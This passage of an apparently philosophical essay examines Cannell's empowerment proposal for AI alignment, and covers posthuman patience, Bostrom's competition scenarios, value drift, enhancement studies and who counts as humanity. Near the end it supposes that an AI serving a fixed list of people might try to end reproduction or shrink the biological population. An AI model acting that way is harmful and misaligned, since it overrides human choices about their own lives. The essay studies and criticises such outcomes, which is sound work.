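John Pollock described a similar problem in *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983). An immortal person has a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever. It is always better to drink it later, but the person must drink it at some time to get anything from it. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne consider other endless series of choices in which each step seems reasonable but the whole series turns out badly. They emphasise the importance of being able to bind oneself to a plan. If Ana can commit to a date, she will do better than if she never spends, even though another date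 would have been better still. Davies similarly answered the infinite beach problem by saying that at some point a spot is good enough.

A limited life also solves the problem, because Ana would save until her last year and then spend everything. So does enough risk, because waiting is no longer worthwhile if there is more than a 1.8 per cent chance each year that she will die, lose the money or stop loving music. Radical life extension removes some of these safeguards, but not the most common one, which is that people get less from each extra unit of what they consume. Someone can attend only so many concerts in a week. An upload might escape that limit by copying herself to attend more, so endless saving could be a greater danger for uploads than for people who merely live a long time.

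### Would posthumans be more patient?

Cannell expects posthumans to approach the limit in his formula. He thinks people discount the future because they can't plan it reliably. More intelligent people can foresee and steer more of the future, so they should discount it less. Death also gives people a reason to prefer earlier benefits, and posthumans might not die.

This conflates how long someone lives with how patient she is. A longer life reduces the share of her wealth that she should spend now, and reduces it much more if she is patient. On the same assumptions as before, with n years left and a discount factor of β, Ana should spend (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ) of her wealth this year. If β is 0.97, extending her remaining life from 40 years to 1,000 lowers that share from 4.3 per cent to 3 per cent, and no further extension would take it below 3 per cent. If she is perfectly patient, she should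 spend 1/n of her wealth this year, so the same extension lowers the share from 2.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Cannell's argument therefore works only if impatience comes almost entirely from uncertainty and fear of death. Some of it surely does, but a person can be certain that a concert will take place next year and that she will be there, yet still prefer to hear it tonight. Better forecasting doesn't obviously remove that preference. More intelligent people do tend to be more patient, but that is weak evidence about minds far beyond the human range.

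Enhancement could also make it harder for Ana to know what she will want in a century, because she would be changing faster. Cannell himself expects mental and cultural change to keep accelerating. As in the choice between the concert seat and the fund, this uncertainty can lead some people to save and others to spend.

### Dividing the future in two

Few people are close to the limit now, so Cannell would have an AI rely on learned values for the short term and on empowerment for the long term. He describes empowerment as a good guide only to what people want in the long term, beyond "some reasonable future time cutoff".

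As the commenter on the hovering copilot warned, no cutoff is easy to justify. A late cutoff requires the learned values to cover the distant years for which Cannell considers them unreliable. Any fixed number of years also creates odd cases at the boundary. Suppose the cutoff is ten years and Ana wants to write an opera that will take eleven. The helper would value the finished opera only for the options it gave her, but if she could write it in nine years, the helper would value it because she loves it. A cutoff that varied with the person and the project would avoid this, but someone would have to specify how it varied, which would require much of the knowledge about people's values that empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

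The cutoff also matters more as people become more patient. Suppose the helper uses learned values for the next hundred years. At a discount factor of 0.97, those years contain about 95 per cent of the weight Ana gives to the future. At 0.999, they contain less than 10 per cent, and empowerment governs the rest. So if Cannell is right that posthumans will discount less, his proposal would leave more of what they care about to a measure that ignores their terminal values.

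People already have goals that reach past any likely cutoff. Ana might want a particular forest to be standing in three hundred years. A helper that maximised long-run options might prefer her descendants to have the choice of felling it, and would score the future no lower if they felled it and gained equally useful options. But Ana values the forest itself. Treating the long-term part of human values as a wish for power leaves out wishes like hers, which are among the most far-sighted that people have.

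A gradual transition would be better than a sharp cutoff. The helper could give learned values less weight as its predictions became less certain, while still giving some weight to wishes like Ana's about the forest. But this approach would lose the simplicity that made empowerment attractive, because someone would have to decide which wishes about the distant future deserve lasting weight.

Cannell thinks that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to drift, and that locking them in could be disastrous. Byrnes replies that these values determine what the distant future will contain. He accepts that they may drift, but he cares very much that later values develop out of human ones, rather than human values being deleted or replaced at random. Their dispute is about how long today's values should shape the future, and no discount factor can settle it. Someone who thinks that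 present people should have no say after a century can regard posthumans who want only power as none of our business. On Byrnes's view, we have reason to care about them now, even if they will be content and nobody alive today will meet them.

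## Whether competition or drift would push posthumans toward power-seeking

Even if nobody rewrote posthumans from outside, those who cared most about gaining resources might end up owning nearly everything. Bostrom (2004) examines this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he argues against the belief that evolution will go on producing better things because it has already produced minds and civilisation. Past progress may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, people would still look back on an unbroken record of success, because they would exist only on planets where life had survived. Even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, it could still take a bad turn, though Bostrom doesn't claim that it will.

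### How people who enjoy life could lose

Bostrom compares eudaemonic agents with fitness-maximisers. Eudaemonic agents, named after the Greek word for flourishing, are conscious and do some things purely because they enjoy them. Fitness-maximisers do only what helps them gain resources and multiply.

In one of his scenarios, uploads start buying mental skills instead of keeping their own. Suppose an upload named Ana rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to express her thoughts, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and manages her life. Each purchase makes her more productive. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves are less productive, so they lose business to the others. The economy could end up as a mass of modules, cleverer and more intricate than anything today, with nobody conscious to benefit. In another scenario, the workers are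 still conscious, but fun has disappeared and they spend their lives on dull, repetitive tasks.

Intelligence and complexity can keep growing in both scenarios, but neither scenario requires anyone to value power for its own sake. The modules may want nothing, and the workers may just be good at their work. Competition favors any trait that helps gain resources, and a terminal desire for power is only one trait that might help.

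Bostrom makes a similar point about children. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm whenever he could, but few men do, because human tastes evolved under different conditions. If technology and society stopped changing, evolution might eventually give people a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of contraception. Competition for resources could likewise produce posthumans who want power for its own sake, or who have narrower urges, such as a love of work, that happen to bring power.

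People can afford concerts today partly because they reproduce slowly enough for the economy to outgrow the population. Uploads could double their numbers in days. Bostrom points out that even if they spread through space at the speed of light, their resources could not keep up with exponential population growth. Unless something limited copying, average income would fall to subsistence, leaving most uploads with nothing to spare for music.

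Music might survive as advertising, since animals and people often show their quality through extravagant displays, as a peacock does with its tail. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much. Uploads need not attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Any displays that survived might also be worthless in themselves. Bostrom's example is the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, whose chiefs competed by destroying wealth in public.

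### Spending 1 per cent a year

A small difference in spending can cause a large shift in wealth. Suppose music lovers and hoarders start with 100 units each and earn the same return. The hoarders reinvest everything, while the music lovers spend 1 per cent of their wealth each year on concerts.

| Years | Music lovers' share of all wealth | Their wealth at a 5% return | Their wealth at no return |
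| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 27% | 4,800 | 37 |
| 200 | 12% | 232,000 | 13 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 26 billion | 0.7 |

The music lovers' share falls in the same way whatever the return, but they grow enormously rich with a return of 5 per cent and are nearly ruined with no return. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between dying out and becoming a shrinking part of the whole. He considers both disastrous, because even in the milder case the fitness-maximisers use up resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares only that music continues somewhere could be satisfied with the milder case, provided the hoarders left the music lovers alone.

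Cannell expects the same pressure and finds it reassuring. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that an AI that empowers people would only be moving in the direction posthumans are already heading.

If Cannell is right about where the trend leads, the AI would not be solely to blame for the lost values. But that doesn't make the outcome good. Bostrom notes that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that good. An AI that followed the trend could also speed it up, and would not help anyone trying to resist it. Cannell could reply that resistance is a waste of effort if the other values are bound to lose, which depends on whether they are at a disadvantage.

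### Saving now and spending later

The music lovers in the table lose because they start spending in the first year. If they instead spent nothing for 500 years, they would still own half of everything and could then put on a great many concerts. Competition would have delayed the concerts without changing what the music lovers want. Even if they spent 0.1 per cent a year, which was the best share for the very patient Ana, they would still have 38 per cent of the total after 500 years.

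The same strategy could work in a race to settle other galaxies. The music lovers' spacecraft would need an extra instruction to start building concert halls once there was nothing left to claim, but this would take up so little memory that it would barely slow the spacecraft down. The race would have to end eventually, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach.

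On this view, competition selects for patience, and people with many different terminal values can be patient. *Should we expect the future to be good* examines an optimistic argument that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made in 2013. His argument relies partly on the idea that people who care about the distant future will gain more influence over it. The critique argues that even if people with our values gained most of the influence, they might not make the future go well. It also argues that so many unknown factors will interact that nobody has a principled way to put precise probabilities on the result.

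Enhancement strengthens the case for saving. On Cannell's account, a drive towards power makes up for an inability to plan far ahead, so posthumans who could plan for centuries would gain less from one. They could work out that power was useful and gather it without wanting it for its own sake.

Someone who wants power as an end may still have some advantage over someone who wants it as a means, because the first is never tempted to spend it and so needs no self-control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions the worry that competition would eventually favour people who want power as an end, even if everyone began by wanting it as a means. He also discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which every chance to trade something good for power gives an advantage to whoever takes it. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how large a disadvantage good values would be.

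Patience also suits some values better than others. A person who wants the universe to contain a lot of music can wait 500 years for it, but one who wants to hear a particular friend play tonight can't. Carlsmith points out that agents have less reason to seek power if their goals are limited in time, or if extra resources soon stop being much use to them. So saving protects large and distant ambitions better than it protects ordinary attachments. Selection for patience could therefore change which terminal values are common, even if it didn't favour power as an end.

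### When waiting does not work

The music lovers must be able to stop saving at some point. If they start spending 1 per cent of their wealth a year after 500 years, while the hoarders keep saving, their share falls from a half to 27 per cent over the following century. The delay has gained them nothing unless it is now safe to own a smaller share. If the hoarders can use their greater wealth to seize what the music lovers have left, the music lovers can never safely start spending.

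*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* records a public talk from July 2025 in which Carlsmith looks for the hardest version of this problem. He asks mainly whether good values could compete at all, rather than whether humans could compete with machines. He argues that values such as consciousness, beauty and the prevention of suffering may be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" values, which aim at growth and power for their own sake. One commenter on the talk guesses that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, and thinks serious precautions would be necessary if defenders lacked a large enough advantage in space warfare.

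Simply having the values may also be expensive. An instruction to build concert halls later costs almost nothing, but keeping a mind that can enjoy them might cost a good deal, as it does for the uploads who refuse to rent modules. If it reduced the music lovers' wealth by 0.01 per cent a year relative to the hoarders', they would still have nearly 49 per cent of the total after 500 years, but less than one part in 20,000 after 100,000 years. They could avoid the cost by storing a plan for a music-loving mind and building it when the race is over. Until then, though, nobody would love music, and whether anyone ever did again would depend on their managers keeping the promise to build that mind.

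Bostrom considers an objection to his own argument, that people who value a eudaemonic life can pay for it themselves, dividing their money between enjoyment and investment as they do today. He doubts this for three reasons. First, the more productive fitness-maximisers might rob them, openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Second, the people who value a eudaemonic life might change their values over the ages, or their descendants might not share them. Third, a million people may all want eudaemonic beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her own contribution will make no noticeable difference, so they may all spend their money on something else, and those beings would then disappear.

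Bostrom's worry about changing values is especially serious for people who wait to spend. After five centuries of thrift, they might be like Mill's misers and no longer want to spend, even if competition had not changed them.

### What could stop the race

One way to protect eudaemonic beings would be to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Bostrom thinks that careful checking could make copies of uploads almost perfectly accurate. But checking couldn't prevent changes that came from learning, growing up or combining new abilities, and a society that banned all of these would stagnate. Even without such changes, some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if they could.

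He therefore prefers to change which traits are advantageous. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support eudaemonic minds. People would still rent modules where these were most useful. But a country that did this alone would produce less than its rivals, and competition between countries would undo the policy. The country might even abandon the policy early because it expected this.

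Bostrom concludes that if competition is leading to one of these futures, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government, a stable alliance, or a shared, self-enforcing moral code. It could leave most of life alone, as long as it could step in when something threatened its basic rules. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might make oppression global and permanent.

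Bostrom's own discussion of war suggests that the alternatives may be less bleak than this. He sees no reason to expect a war between eudaemonic beings and everyone else. Mixed alliances could form, and advanced beings might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an ally. Some eudaemonic beings could then bargain for protection and end up on the winning side. But the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would prefer to form one without a war.

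In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi allows for more ways out. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

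Competition seems weaker today, but Assadi suggests this may be temporary. Many people are now rich enough to have choices, and technology changes too fast for any one way of life to drive out the rest. Both conditions could end if growth and invention reached their limits.

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future. With a defensive advantage, a community could ignore its more ambitious neighbours without having to control them, and the music lovers could safely spend. Suppose a world government has a 50 per cent chance, coordination has the same chance if there is no world government, and a defensive advantage has the same chance if both of these fail. The chance of having none of them is then 12.5 per cent. Assadi offers this kind of calculation as a lower bound on the risk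 for anyone who thinks an evolutionary future would be inevitable if all three were absent. He doesn't defend any particular figures, and he leaves open how bad such a future would be.

He also describes how competition might lead digital minds to evolve to concentrate better and be more committed to their work, either because they enjoyed it more or because they were more afraid of doing it badly. In a race to settle space, a scenario Assadi takes from the economist Robin Hanson, the winners might be those whose main goal was to reproduce and claim more territory. Competition produces both the workers and the settlers, but the settlers are much closer to the posthumans who want only power.

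### Values that wander

Values could also disappear without competition. Inherited tastes and feelings now change very slowly, which limits how far fashions in values can go. If people could edit their genes and brains, they could change these too, and each generation's values would help shape what the next generation valued.

Suppose that people value 100 things for their own sake, and that each generation replaces one of them at random with something new. Every generation approves of the change, since it keeps 99 of the things it cares about. After 100 generations, about 37 of the original values remain on average. After 500, the average is less than one. The proportions are the same as in the contest with the hoarders, because 1 per cent is lost at each step in both cases, though here people still value 100 different things at the end. Power might be one of them, but random replacement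 doesn't favour it over anything else.

Steiner's analogy of water running downhill assumed that many streams shared a slope. With drift alone there need not be one, so people could end up with almost any values and then stop changing. If each change has a 1 per cent chance of making people want no further changes, they are more likely than not to have stopped after 69 generations, by which time half the original values have gone. They would then keep whatever values they happened to have when they stopped.

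One could reply that sensible people would not agree to this. As Gandhi's refusal of the pill shows, they have a reason to protect their terminal values. Much of what looks like a change in values is also only a change in beliefs about means. Someone who stops despising foreigners after meeting some may have cared about human happiness all along. People who take a drug to reduce their appetite do change a desire, but usually because they already wanted to be healthy or attractive.

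The reply is weaker because people can't always tell which of their desires are terminal. Hunger, for example, feels like wanting food for its own sake, whatever a person later decides about it. Many religious people also want to become better people, at least partly for its own sake, and that includes wanting different things. For them, refusing all changes to their terminal values would go against one of those values.

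People might also stop editing once they had corrected a few obvious faults, such as a tendency to cruelty. Or they might have wise AI advisers who noticed that the changes were leading somewhere bad. Such advisers would help if they judged changes by what people had wanted at the start, but if they served whatever people wanted at the time, they would adopt each new set of values along with everyone else. Bostrom suggests that an upload could appoint a copy of herself to oversee a change and reverse it if the copy disapproves, a safeguard that could work without an AI. Ana could leave a copy of her forty-year-old self in charge, although that copy might not understand what the later Ana was doing, or why.

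Drift is more dangerous to present values when combined with competition. Suppose that each year one in a thousand music lovers becomes a hoarder and one in a thousand hoarders becomes a music lover, each taking an average share of their group's wealth with them. Without competition, each group would end up with half the wealth. If the music lovers also spend 1 per cent of their wealth a year, their share settles at about 9 per cent. It stays above zero because some hoarders keep becoming music lovers. If the hoarders learned to prevent their own values from changing, that flow would stop and the music lovers' share would fall towards zero.

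## What happens to people's motives when their minds change

Nobody alive is radically enhanced, so the rates of drift in these examples are guesses. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of ordinary people of differing ability, studies of patients who take a drug that weakens a craving, and surveys that ask people which changes to themselves they would refuse.

### Intelligence and patience

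Cannell expects more intelligent beings to discount the future less, and more intelligent people already tend to do so. Psychologists measure discounting by offering people choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. They found no evidence of publication bias, which occurs when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. The result did not depend on the type of intelligence or the measure of discounting.

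A correlation of 0.23 is modest. Intelligence would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in patience. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random is the more patient one about 57 per cent of the time. The link was weaker still in studies that used chance to decide whether people were paid, or which of their choices they were paid for. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* cites a similar result from an early experiment with children and sweets, in which self-control and intelligence had a correlation of 0.29.

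Some of this may reflect skill at arithmetic rather than patience. In *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence*, Basile and Toplak (2015) gave 99 university students choices about money, and the more intelligent students were more willing to wait for larger rewards. One of the scores counted only the choices in which waiting was the better deal at ordinary interest rates. Someone who notices that waiting earns a generous return has a reason to wait even if she cares no more about next year than anyone else does, because she can live on her savings in the meantime. A treatment that improved Ana's arithmetic could therefore change her choices without changing her discount factor. In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues investigated another possible explanation, that patient choices depend on working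 memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

Income and schooling don't seem to fully explain the link between cognition and discounting. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* describes a study of about 385 older people without dementia. Those with weaker cognition discounted future rewards more steeply, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, income and chronic illness. The link held when they left out the ten people with the lowest scores on a screening test.

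But none of these studies made anyone more intelligent. Patience and intelligence may share a cause, such as upbringing, in which case a drug that raised intelligence might not raise patience. The studies also cover only the human range of intelligence, and the trend may not continue beyond it.

Suppose it did. A posthuman ten standard deviations above average in intelligence, far beyond anyone alive, would then be 2.3 standard deviations above average in patience. About one person in a hundred is already that patient. So even a generous reading of the evidence doesn't suggest that posthumans would have the near-perfect patience Cannell's formula requires.

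### Intelligence and concern for others

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) report the largest survey of this kind in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. It covers more than patience and includes 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together contain about 90 per cent of the world's population. The researchers chose the questions by testing which ones best predicted people's behaviour in experiments with real money. To measure patience, interviewers offered a series of imaginary choices, such as between 100 euros today and 107.50 euros in a year. Someone who finds those two equally good has a discount factor of about 0.93.

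Interviewers also asked people to rate their own mathematical skill, and Falk and colleagues use these ratings as a rough sign of cognitive ability. The table shows the difference in each preference, in standard deviations, associated with one extra point of self-rated skill among people in the same country.

| Preference | What the questions covered | Difference per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patience | Money now or more later; willingness to wait | +0.028 |
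| Risk taking | Choices between lotteries and sure sums; willingness to take risks | +0.046 |
| Returning favours | A gift in exchange for help; willingness to return a favour | +0.038 |
| Punishing wrongs | Willingness to take revenge or punish unfairness | +0.040 |
| Altruism | A donation; willingness to give to good causes | +0.044 |
| Trust | Belief that other people have the best intentions | +0.056 |

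People who rate their mathematical skill higher tend to be slightly more altruistic, the opposite of what we would expect if greater ability made people care only about their own advantage. A difference of five points in self-rated skill goes with 0.22 standard deviations more altruism and 0.14 more patience. People with higher self-rated skill are also somewhat more willing to take revenge, so higher skill doesn't simply go with better character.

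Part of this link may come from how people describe themselves, since someone who thinks well of her own mathematics may also think well of her own generosity. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that self-rated mathematics is an imperfect measure of cognitive ability. The six preferences also don't include a wish for power. A person can give to good causes and still want power, so the survey is evidence only against the idea that ability drives out concern for others.

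If competition selects for patience, as the example of the thrifty music lovers suggested, other values might change along with it. Falk and colleagues also compared national averages across the 76 countries and found a correlation of −0.01 between patience and altruism, so the more patient countries were neither more nor less altruistic. Averages can hide links between individuals, but there is no sign here that patience makes people less kind.

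The survey also gives a rough picture of how adults' preferences vary with age. Falk and colleagues found that patience was greatest in middle age, older people were less willing to take risks, and altruism hardly varied. But the interviewers spoke to each person only once, so we can't tell whether older people differ because they have aged or because they grew up in a different world. The pattern for patience also varied with a country's level of development, which suggests that circumstances matter as well as age. Even a complete record of how preferences change over a human life would cover less than a tenth of a thousand-year life.

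### A drug that weakens a desire

Unlike comparisons of people who differ in ability, randomised trials can show what happens to at least some of a person's desires when her brain changes. Several recent trials tested semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, on people with alcohol use disorder, who find it hard to control their drinking.

In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), 48 adults received either the drug or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide had weaker cravings, with an estimated effect of −0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.73 to −0.06). They drank on just as many days, but had less to drink on those days. The smokers among them also cut down on cigarettes.

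In a larger, 26-week trial in Copenhagen, Mette Kruse Klausen and colleagues gave semaglutide or a placebo to 108 patients with alcohol use disorder and obesity, and offered all of them cognitive behavioural therapy (*Once weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, 2026). The share of days with heavy drinking fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and by 26.4 on the placebo, according to AJMC's *GLP-1s Reduce Heavy Drinking Days in Patients With Obesity, Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026). NIH's *GLP-1 plus therapy can reduce heavy drinking* reports that cravings also fell further on the drug, and that 88 of the 108 patients completed the trial. The patients on the placebo also improved a great deal, perhaps because of the therapy or their own decision to seek help.

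Other results are less clear. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) mentions a recent trial in which a drug from the same family had no overall effect on heavy drinking, though participants with obesity responded strongly. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of semaglutide tablets with 50 patients. After six weeks, researchers had them hold and smell their favourite drink for three minutes and then say how much they craved alcohol. The drug made no significant difference to their answers, but the patients who took it reported fewer cravings in daily life and drank less when they drank. The researchers wondered whether a single question measures craving well. If a desire this simple is hard to measure, it would be much harder to tell whether Ana still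 loved music for its own sake.

The Copenhagen patients had asked for help to drink less. They apparently didn't want to want alcohol, so by David Lewis's test the drug removed an obstacle to what they valued. The 48 adults in the earlier trial had agreed to take the drug but were not seeking treatment. Some of them may have been content to want a drink, and if so, the drug weakened a desire they had no wish to lose.

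Semaglutide also shows that a treatment can change desires that have little to do with its purpose. Doctors prescribe the drug for weight loss, but it also affects drinking and smoking. Ana might take something for her memory and find that it had changed how much she wanted company. The trials give no reason to expect that particular change, but they make it harder to assume that an enhancement will affect only the capacity it targets.

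The semaglutide trials also differ greatly from the feared case in which one desire replaces all the others, because the drug weakened a desire that was too strong. Other drugs can do the opposite. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively while taking medicines that imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Their experience shows that a change in brain chemistry can make one desire crowd out others, though the desire here is for gambling rather than power. The semaglutide trials followed people for half a year at most and mainly measured drinking and craving, so they can't show whether friendships or deeper commitments changed.

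### The traits people would leave alone

People might keep their values by refusing treatments that threaten those values. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people in four studies whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. They were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

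Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports that people ranked reflexes and rote memory lowest among the traits, with musical ability not far above. Ana might therefore have been more willing to accept a treatment that affected her music than one that affected her kindness. But musical ability is a skill, and people might have ranked the love of music much higher.

The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) gives more detail on the first study. For each trait, people could say they would take a pill to improve it, wished it were better but would not take a pill, or had no wish to improve it. Having no wish to improve explained only 25 per cent of the reluctance. Fear of changing "who I fundamentally am" explained 40 per cent, and this fear was greatest for the traits that people considered most fundamental. Many people, then, would like to be better in these respects but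 don't want a drug to do it, unlike Gandhi, who refuses his pill because he objects to the person he would become.

That makes their refusal easier to overcome. When Riis and colleagues showed people advertisements describing a drug as enabling their fundamental self instead of enhancing it, interest in improving a fundamental trait rose, and the preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared. This may work because people think well of their deepest selves. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, recommends a replication of earlier research on the link between morality and belief in a true self. If Ana believes that she is kind deep down, a drug for kindness can look like a way to become more herself. She could accept hundreds of treatments for that reason, regardless of how they actually changed her.

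*Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues, 2018), a later survey, at first seems to contradict Riis and colleagues. It described an imaginary brain stimulator called Ceremode, which could improve one trait at a time without side effects. The traits were eight of the most fundamental from the earlier research, including kindness, empathy and motivation, and eight of the least fundamental. About half of the 894 participants rated how likely they were to use Ceremode on themselves, and the rest rated how likely they were to use it on other people. The questions covered both enhancing healthy people and repairing the effects of a brain injury.

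Based on the figures that Medaglia and colleagues give, people rated changes to fundamental traits about 0.17 points lower than other changes on a five-point scale when the device was for themselves, and about 0.18 points higher when it was for someone else. These differences nearly cancel out, so overall people were just as willing to change fundamental traits as the others, with a difference of 0.006 points, well within what chance would produce. The survey therefore supports the earlier finding for people's own minds, although the effect is small.

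Medaglia and colleagues were most surprised by respondents' willingness to change other people's fundamental traits. They suggest that respondents may have wanted to restore the true selves of people with brain injuries. Respondents were more willing to change others than themselves, even though they considered changing themselves slightly more acceptable. The survey concerned an imaginary device, and people might act differently if it existed. But if people do protect their own characters more than those of others, values would be less safe when someone else decides whether to change them.

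### People who refuse at any price

A survey experiment suggests that some people's refusal is firmer. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) described one imaginary technology to each of 5,556 Americans. They varied its benefit, its method, its side effects and whether it restored a lost capacity or enhanced a normal one. About 53 per cent said they would adopt it. Calling the technology enhancing instead of restorative lowered that figure by about five percentage points, although the change in capability was the same. The prospect of severe side effects lowered it by about as much.

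Among people who read about health or productivity, about 28 per cent said they would not adopt the technology however great the benefit. Describing the technology as enhancing raised this share by about nine percentage points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5. In their own words, those who always refused wrote more about moral boundaries, human nature and dependence, whereas adopters wrote about usefulness. The refusers' position is more absolute than G. A. Cohen's conservatism, which a large enough benefit could outweigh.

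Most of those who would never adopt the technology didn't want to forbid it to others, and only about 6 per cent of all respondents wanted a ban. The largest group, about 44 per cent, wanted to keep it legal under strict controls. If enhanced people then gained an advantage at work, those who refused would face the competitive pressure in Vaccari's example. Technologies that raised productivity caused more ethical concern than any other kind, yet people wanted less regulation of them and favoured subsidies for their use. Immordino and colleagues think this reflects a concern about fair access rather than safety.

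This experiment used technologies that offered cosmetic, health or productivity benefits, so it can't show how many people would refuse a change to their kindness or their friendships. Even if Ana refused every drug for kindness, a drug for memory could still alter her attachments indirectly and end her friendships. Agar's worry about couples concerns cognitive enhancement, and memory and concentration are among the traits that people are most willing to improve.

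### Implants and inherited changes

Some of the tools for larger changes already exist as medicine. Immordino and colleagues note that American regulators approved the first therapy based on the gene-editing method CRISPR in December 2023, for sickle cell disease. Researchers have tested implants that connect the brain to a computer since the 2000s, and the company Neuralink first implanted one in a person in January 2024. In 2018, a widely condemned experiment led to the birth of children from gene-edited embryos. None of these produced a posthuman, and their effects on patients' illnesses are weak evidence of what a much more powerful version would do to motives.

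Implants and embryo editing would put values at risk in different ways. An adult with an implant can compare her earlier wishes with her later ones. If her doctors can switch the device off, she can also find out whether she still approves of the change without it. An embryo has no wishes yet, so editing embryos or choosing between them, both proposed ways to raise intelligence, can't make anyone lose a value she already holds. Either method could still change which values are common in the next generation, and a child with edited genes could pass the edits on to her own children.

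The Americans in the survey made a similar distinction. They were slightly more willing to use a technology themselves if it used genetic methods, but they wanted stricter regulation of genetic changes only if the changes would be inherited.

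## Who counts as part of the human population

Editing an embryo takes nothing away from anyone alive, but it could help to produce a generation with no interest in music. Whether human values would then have survived depends on the scope of the human population, which is the rule for deciding whose values or power count, so studies of brains and motives can't settle the question.

Suppose we could ask everyone in the world two hundred years from now whether they care about things like music and friendship for their own sake. The table gives invented results for four scopes, each wider than the one above it.

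| Scope | Members | Members who still care | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alive today | 1 billion survivors | 0.9 billion | 90% |
| All biological humans | 10 billion | 7 billion | 70% |
| Descendants of any kind, including uploads and copies | 100 billion | 10 billion | 10% |
| All agents | 1,000 billion | 10 billion | 1% |

Whether human values have survived almost intact or nearly vanished in the same world depends on who counts as part of the human population. Seven of the eight billion people alive today have died by then, and if we count them as losses too, the top figure falls from 90 per cent to 11 per cent. But the 10 billion who still care outnumber everyone alive now, so someone who counted people instead of shares could say that human values had spread.

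### What an agent would do for each population

The choice of whom to count as part of humanity matters more when somebody acts on it. An AI or a government trying to serve humanity would behave differently depending on whom it included.

| Scope | Human values survive if | Human values disappear if | What an agent serving this population has reason to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alive now | These people keep their values, or change them in ways they would approve of | They die or their values drift | Keep them alive and powerful, and limit births |
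| All biological humans to come | Each generation passes its values on | Later generations want other things, or everyone uploads | Encourage births and oppose uploading |
| Descendants of any kind | Posthumans hold values that grew out of ours | Posthumans want only power, or something unrelated to us | Help people to upload, and perhaps to copy themselves |
| All agents | Such values exist somewhere | No agent holds them | Spread power among all agents, human or not |

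The first row fits Cannell's suspicion that an AI serving a fixed list of people might try to end reproduction. He observes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that reproduction takes far more of people's resources than sex does. If the AI works only for the people on its list, other people's children mainly use up resources. This reason to end reproduction weakens as the AI serves a wider population, because a new child then belongs to that population.

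Counting only biological humans causes a different problem. Cannell finds it plausible that an AI empowering humanity would want people to upload and would reduce the biological population, which he sees as continuing a trend in richer and better educated societies. Under this definition, that outcome would be a catastrophe even if every upload kept all her values, while a biological human who wanted only power would still count in full.

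Cannell leans towards a wide scope. He asks whether his AI would also serve animals, aliens, the dead or fictional characters, and answers "Maybe yes". Some people already care about animals or try to carry out the wishes of the dead. He expects wider conceptions of agency to be more robust in the long term. One reason is that an AI that served only those on a list would have to decide after each of Ana's treatments whether she still belonged on it, and a mistake would leave her unprotected. An AI that served every agent would avoid that problem, but it would serve the old Ana, who wants only more capability, as readily as the young one. A wide scope therefore gives the AI no reason to preserve human traits such as a love of music.

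Counting agents is also harder than counting people. Cannell mentions a proposal to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. He regards organisations as agents, and also each half of a brain, though the two halves normally cooperate so well that they act as one. An orchestra of 80 musicians might then count as 80 agents, as 81 if the orchestra itself is included, or as 161 if each musician is also counted as two brain halves instead of one person.

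### Adding up a population's power

Heitzig and Potham propose a formula for the power of a whole population. It starts from their measure of individual power, which depends on how reliably a person could attain many possible goals:

P = −log2 (2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + … + 2^(−Iₙ))

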